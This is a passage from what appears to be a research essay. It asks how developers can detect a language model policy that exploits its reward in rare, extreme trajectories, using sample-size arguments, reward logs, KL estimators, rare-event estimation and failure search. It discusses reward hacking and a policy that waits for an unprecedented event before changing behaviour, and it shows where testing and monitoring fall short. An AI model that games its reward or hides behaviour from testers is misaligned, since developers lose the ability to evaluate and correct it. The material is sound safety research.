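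*On Stein's lemma in hypotheses testing in general non-asymptotic case* (2023) notes that the lemma is intended for problems in which one of the two errors is much more serious than the other. That is usually true here. A false alarm may take a few days to investigate, whereas a miss may lead developers to release a model without knowing the worst thing it does.

### What one sighting proves

A single extreme trajectory can be enough to tell the policies apart. It is p/q times as probable under the trained policy as under the base policy, which is a factor of a million for the middle policy. An observer who gave the trained policy a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 should now give it about 99.9%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Tulsiani proves, no other test is less likely than one based on this ratio both to mistake the base policy for the trained one and to make the reverse mistake.

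To calculate the ratio, however, the observer must know q, and a rate of one in 10 billion is hard to estimate by sampling. Suppose the observer sees a strange output once in 10,000 samples from the trained policy and never in 10,000 samples from the base policy. This is hardly any evidence that the policies differ, because if both produced such outputs equally often, a single one would have a 50% chance of appearing in the trained policy's sample. With a million samples from the base policy, that chance would be only about 1%. The comparison therefore requires far more samples from the base policy than from the trained policy.

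The observer must also recognise the trajectory. Low probability alone doesn't identify it, because almost every long response is improbable. If each token of an ordinary 100-token answer had a probability of about 37%, the whole answer would have a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. The observer also can't rely on picking out the strangest output in a large sample, because every sample from the base policy has a strangest output too.

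An observer who sees only the outputs doesn't know their proxy reward either. A response that the reward model scores at 200,000 might be a page of gibberish, or it might look like a mediocre answer with an odd phrase in it. If a reviewer recognises only half of the extreme trajectories, the sample must be twice as large, or about 60,000 for the middle policy.

False flags increase the number of responses needed much more. Suppose the reviewer recognises every extreme trajectory but also flags one ordinary response in 1,000, and can't tell the false flags from the correct ones. The reviewer would then flag 0.10% of the base policy's responses and 0.11% of the trained policy's. Telling these rates apart with a total error of 5% takes about 1.6 million responses, even if the reviewer knows both rates in advance.

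### Rare per run, common in use

A behaviour that testers would probably miss can still occur often once a model is widely used. If the KL-regularised policy produces it in one run in 10,000, 100 million runs would contain about 10,000 cases. The base policy, at one in 10 billion, would most likely produce none in that many runs. If people ran the KL-regularised policy 100 million times a day, the first case would occur after about nine seconds on average.

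Someone still has to find these cases, though. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of the 100 million outputs at random has the same 9.5% chance of seeing one as a tester with 1,000 samples. Scale helps when users notice and report strange outputs, or when automated checks cover every run. If a single case can cause a catastrophe, finding it during use is too late.

Drug regulators also rely on reports from after a product's release. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review, stresses that a drug may cause an adverse event that never appeared in its trials. When an event first appears after a drug goes on sale, regulatory guidance advises against calculating its frequency from voluntary reports and recommends applying the rule of three to the trial data instead. The review warns that the rule can make the event seem more common than it is. Developers who receive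 a few complaints about strange outputs would also struggle to estimate how often they occur, because they wouldn't know how many users had seen such outputs and not reported them.

Exploitation can also be too rare to appear at this scale. A policy that took extreme trajectories once in a billion times would have a 90% chance of producing none in 100 million runs. In the Pareto example, it would need scores above 10 billion to gain the same average reward. The base policy produces such scores only once in 10²⁰ trajectories, so training would be very unlikely to find them by chance.

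### When the test sample is unrepresentative

The sample sizes above assume that the extreme trajectory is equally likely in every run. A real policy may take it only in response to certain prompts. Suppose 1% of users ask about tax, and the policy takes an extreme trajectory in 1% of its answers to them and never elsewhere. The overall rate is then one in 10,000. A tester who never asks about tax will never see a case. One who asks only about tax needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one, and one who draws prompts at random from actual use needs about 30,000.

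The drug-safety review notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age or sex. In this example, about 100 of 10,000 clean outputs from actual use would concern tax. The upper limit on the rate of extreme answers would therefore be about 3% for tax, compared with 0.03% for the whole sample.

Repeated samples from the same prompt are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose the policy always exploits one prompt in 10,000 and never exploits the others. Sampling 30 responses to each of 1,000 prompts gives only a 9.5% chance of seeing an exploit. Sampling one response to each of 30,000 prompts produces the same number of outputs but gives a 95% chance.

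Cohen and colleagues describe a policy that waits for an unprecedented event before changing its behaviour, so no number of actions observed before the event can reveal it. In one of their examples, the event is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. This event could not occur in a test environment without email, so a clean result there would provide no evidence about what the policy does afterwards. Testers can try to create unusual situations, but Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

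## What reward records, probabilities and directed search add

A developer can usually examine more than a model's outputs. Training software calculates a reward for every trajectory, and anyone with both the trained policy and the reference model can calculate how probable a response is under each.

### Rewards seen during training

The first version of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* said that it could be impossible to tell from a policy's actions alone whether it was exploiting its reward or was identical to the base policy. A reader objected that training could hardly produce such an exploiting policy without sampling some of the extreme trajectories. If their rewards were high enough to change the policy despite their rarity, it "should be trivial to catch them as outliers". The one exception the reader saw was a model that aims at reward itself, works out the reward function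 and takes an extreme trajectory it has never tried, but the reader considered this much more speculative.

Kwa accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". Kwa still worried that future training methods might optimise better, leading the model to pursue reward in situations that it never met in training or that people cannot inspect for outliers. For instance, an agent might simulate situations internally without joining them into a trajectory. Kwa had no particular sense that the field was moving in this direction.

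The objection is largely right about current methods, which must sample a trajectory, or something similar, before they can reinforce it. But a policy could generalise from similar trajectories to one that training never sampled, even without reasoning about its reward. Suppose the score rises with each repetition of an odd phrase, and training has sampled responses with up to five repetitions. The policy might later write fifty and score higher than any response on record. The record would still contain the milder exploits, though they might not stand out. The objection makes no difference for an outsider who sees only outputs.

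The middle policy in the earlier Pareto table has an average reward of 22, compared with 2 for the base policy. A reward record of 1,000 trajectories from the middle policy usually contains no extreme one, so its average is about 2 and shows no gain. If the record contains one extreme trajectory, its average is at least 102. A record of this size therefore almost never has an average near 22.

The highest score is far more informative. If the policy kept the same rate for 300 training steps of 256 responses each, about eight of the 76,800 responses would score above 100,000. The base policy's highest score in that many responses would typically be about 300. An alarm set at 10,000 would catch all eight, and the base policy would trigger it in about one run in 1,300.

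Such an alarm works only if the software logs individual raw rewards and someone investigates the outliers. A smoothed chart of average reward would show a rise, which is what developers hope to see. A log of normalised advantages would also hide the problem, because normalisation removes the size of a lone outlier's reward.

With a pass/fail reward, there are no outliers to find, since an exploit earns the same 1 as an honest solution. Reward records also wouldn't help with the bounded rewards in Cohen and colleagues' argument, where the danger comes from an imperfect base policy. Even when an exploit does produce an outlier, people may see it too late. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* lists likely sources of heavy-tailed reward, including bugs in physics simulators, which can produce values thousands of times greater than normal, and an agent trained to maximise its wealth,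 which might hack its bank account or cause hyperinflation. An outlier in a simulator does no damage, but an agent that trains in the real world may have done the damage before anyone sees the score.

Developers can also keep using the reward model after training to score each response automatically. This would remove nearly all the false flags that raised the number of responses needed to 1.6 million in the earlier example of a human reviewer. Developers would still need about 30,000 responses, because the extreme trajectory has to occur before the model can score it.

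### Comparing probabilities

In Kwa and colleagues' construction, even ordinary trajectories carry some evidence, because the trained policy lowers the log-probability of each by the same amount, about 0.0001 nats when p is one in 10,000. An observer with exact probabilities from the trained and reference models could detect this reduction in a single ordinary trajectory and calculate p from it.

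We cannot tell from the deficit where the missing probability went. A policy that added a harmless greeting to one response in 10,000, chosen at random, would have the same deficit in all the others.

Real training also changes ordinary responses by far more than the deficit. At a divergence of 10 nats, the average log-ratio is 100,000 times the size of the deficit. Even if the log-ratios of ordinary responses had a standard deviation of only 1 nat around a known average, an observer would need about 100 million responses to reduce the standard error to 0.0001 nats, the size of the deficit. That is over 3,000 times as many as the observer needs for a 95% chance of seeing an extreme trajectory. In practice, the observer doesn't know the average either, because useful changes also shift it.

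Rounding can also hide small differences between log-probabilities. Near −1,000, adjacent values are about 0.00006 apart in 32-bit arithmetic and 4 apart in the 16-bit format bfloat16. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that when software calculates log-probabilities separately under two nearly equal distributions, it can round them to the same value, so subtracting them gives zero. Working from the differences between the models' raw outputs avoids most of this error, but 32-bit rounding can erase small differences there too, and Amos knows of no simple fix. The paper's examples isolate the arithmetic, so they do not show how much these errors matter in training.

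The exact KL divergence could reveal the policy, since it is about 0.0013 nats rather than zero, but software usually estimates the divergence from samples. Amos lists three common estimators, each an average over responses from the trained policy. The simplest averages the log-ratio log(π/π₀), another averages half its square, and the third, which uses a control variate, averages π₀/π − 1 + log(π/π₀). The table applies them to the middle policy.

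| Estimator | Value for an ordinary trajectory | Value for an extreme trajectory | Estimate from 1,000 samples with one extreme | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | −0.0001 | 13.8 | 0.014 | 0.0013 |
| Half the squared log-ratio | 0.000000005 | 95 | 0.095 | 0.0095 |
| Control variate | 0.000000005 | 12.8 | 0.013 | 0.0013 |

Most samples of 1,000 trajectories contain no extreme ones, and the first column of figures shows the estimates in that case. The log-ratio gives a slightly negative divergence, while the control variate and half the squared log-ratio give almost exactly zero. If a sample contains one extreme trajectory, the log-ratio and the control variate overstate the divergence about tenfold, and half the squared log-ratio overstates it more than seventyfold.

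*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that the log-ratio estimator can give negative values, although the true divergence is never negative. The estimator is unbiased and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, but here it would take about 1.2 million responses to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true divergence. A sample without an extreme trajectory would not reveal this imprecision, because in the ideal construction all its log-ratios are equal and its estimated standard error is zero.

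A developer can do better by comparing the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position, not just the token the policy chose. How much this helps depends on how the extreme trajectory begins. If it opens with a token the base policy would choose there only once in 10 billion times, then continues predictably, the comparison at the first position gives the full 0.0013 nats, whatever the policy goes on to write.

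Suppose instead that the trajectory is ten tokens long, and the base policy gives each token a probability of 10% given the ones before. The whole trajectory is just as improbable, but the first position now contributes only about 0.00000005 nats. About 97% of the divergence arises after the trajectory's first four tokens, and even the trained policy writes those four tokens only once in 5,000 responses. An exploit that starts like an ordinary answer therefore remains hard to find by this method.

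Extreme trajectories are hard to find, but once someone has found one, running its text through the policy and the reference model gives its probability under each, even if that is one in 10 billion and no feasible sample would contain it. If the same exploit can take many forms, the probability of one text is only a lower bound on the exploit's probability.

### Estimating the probability of a known behaviour

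Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the event is common. It weights each occurrence by its original probability divided by its probability under the proposal. For example, if a modified model produces some behaviour half the time, and each instance is 5,000 times as probable under the modified model as under the original, the original model's rate is one in 10,000.

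*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested two such methods on transformers with one to four layers. The models always chose their most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. Wu and Hilton defined eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and jumbled English words, and ran about 4.3 billion examples of each to measure how often particular tokens appeared. They chose tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 model calls to estimate those frequencies.

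The importance-sampling methods used the model's gradients to find inputs that favoured the chosen token. A third method split the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts instead of searching for inputs. It treated the parts as independent and recombined them in every possible pairing, which turned n samples into n² artificial ones. All three methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

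Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that do not search, because a search can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a secure hash function produce a chosen output, but we can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's outputs as random. An exploit that depends on an obscure combination of words could be similarly hard to find.

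The ranking also depended on a correction that an evaluator could not make in practice, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which the accuracy measure could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In a safety test, a zero estimate is the worst kind of error because it makes the model look safe.

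Parulekar and Liu replaced the search with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For instance, a probability of one in a billion could be split into nine steps of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the internal activations that come closest to producing the chosen token, copies them and varies the copies. It returned zero less often than the importance-sampling methods and was less prone to overestimate than the recombination method, though its errors varied more from token to token. The recombination method did better when underestimates counted much more heavily than overestimates, so a developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

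These methods all require a precise description of the inputs and a formal test for the behaviour. In the experiments, the behaviour was a single token, which is far simpler than a trajectory. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could act as the test, for example by judging whether a piece of code has a bug. They also propose a deliberately broad range of inputs, so that any situation the model might meet in use has a nonzero probability. This is one of the few ideas that could reveal a policy that changes its behaviour only after an unprecedented event, but only if the range includes that event and the estimate is accurate at extremely low probabilities.

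*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the present problem because it fixes the prompt and studies the randomness in the model's responses. The study tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. It is therefore common for ordinary models to have rare bad outputs, and seeing one is not in itself a sign of catastrophic Goodhart.

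To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. The vector was the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They kept the unsafe version close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

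At the middle policy's rate of one in 10,000, it takes 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing an extreme trajectory. Angell and colleagues' method appears to need far fewer when, as in their case, the behaviour is known in advance, a judge can recognise it and a proposal produces it often. If the extreme trajectory were high-scoring gibberish, steering the model towards harmful answers might not make it any more frequent. A sample of 500 would then have a 95% chance of containing no instance, in which case the estimate would be zero. Even small, innocent changes to a request's wording could also change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

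*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model rather than a modified one. It pauses at intervals to group the unfinished responses, then allocates more of its remaining samples to the promising groups. The evaluator still has to specify the event, and the unfinished text has to contain some sign that the event is becoming more likely. A trajectory that looks ordinary until just before it diverges from ordinary responses would give little warning.

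*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as being at an early stage. Its framework separates estimating how often rare events occur from exploring what they look like. It uses one function to measure the property of interest in a response and another to make sampling favour rare cases. For a policy suspected of exploiting its reward, the proxy reward could serve as both functions. The evaluator could then search for the exploit without knowing what it looks like, as long as it scores highly.

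### Forecasting from smaller samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that have not yet occurred in testing. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to that prompt will show a specified behaviour. This probability varies greatly between prompts, and a prompt that always seems safe in a small test may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. They use the ten highest values in a test set to estimate the highest value in a much larger set.

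The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations. When the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability should shrink in magnitude by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The natural logarithms are −13.8 and −9.2, a factor of two thirds, so the next is about −6.1. This gives a forecast of about one in 460 for the riskiest 0.01%.

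Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

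Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes only one pass through the model. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and checked them for a keyword. Forecasts from this smaller test were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The method requires the developer to name the behaviour in advance and to draw test prompts from the same distribution as prompts in use. Risk must also rise smoothly from the safest prompts to the riskiest. It doesn't if a policy always exploits one prompt in 10,000 and never exploits the others, and a test of 1,000 prompts would then probably measure every elicitation probability as zero. If the policy instead exploited every prompt once in 10,000 times, there would be no tail to extrapolate, and the developer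 would have to sample responses or calculate the probability of a known one.

### Searching for failures

Methods that search directly for failures are older. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body upright. After about 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than training took, for a 95% chance of finding one fall.

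The agent fell too rarely to provide enough training data, so the researchers trained a network on records of earlier, weaker versions, which fell more often, to predict which starting positions would lead to failure. In the median case, testing the positions the network rated most dangerous found a humanoid fall in 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. In the driving task, this method found a crash in 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The network also reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, from 510,000 with random testing to 15,000.

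A simpler search retried the starting positions that had caused failures during training, which the developers had already recorded. For the humanoid, it typically needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, an elevenfold reduction. It was less reliable, because an agent can learn to handle the positions on which it once failed and still fail on others. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the recorded positions led to a fall.

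The approach of Uesato and colleagues needs an automatic test for failure and weaker agents that fail in related ways. If a policy learns to exploit its reward, its earlier versions are poor substitutes for these agents because they exploit the reward less often than the final version. The searcher also controls only the starting conditions, so if the policy exploits its reward at the same rate on every prompt, choosing prompts won't make exploits easier to find.

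Jones and colleagues warn that optimising for a behaviour can miss it by searching in the wrong place, or can find an instance too improbable ever to occur in use. The best sequence from Kwa and colleagues' search of the Starling reward model is an example of such an improbable instance. A useful search must therefore look for trajectories that have both a high reward and a realistic probability under the trained policy.

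A developer could search for rare high-reward trajectories by taking a copy of the suspect policy, removing the KL penalty and continuing to train it on the same reward. If the policy takes an extreme trajectory once in 10,000 times, the first 10,000 responses have a 63% chance of including one, and training could then make it common enough to see. The same training on the base policy, which takes that trajectory once in 10 billion times, would almost certainly not find it. If the trajectory appeared much earlier in the copy than in the base policy, that would be evidence that the first round of training had already raised its probability. The developer could confirm this by comparing the discovered text's probability under the original trained policy and the base policy.

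None of these studies tests that procedure, and it could fail. Lyu and colleagues found that no pass/fail exploit took hold in their main runs below about 1.9 rewarded responses per step. At this rate, a step of 256 responses would contain an average of 0.026 rewarded responses. The training would need either far bigger batches or raw rewards, so that a single enormous score could have a large effect. It would also need prompts that allow the exploit. If the policy changes its behaviour only after an event that never occurs in the test environment, further training there would not affect the changed behaviour.
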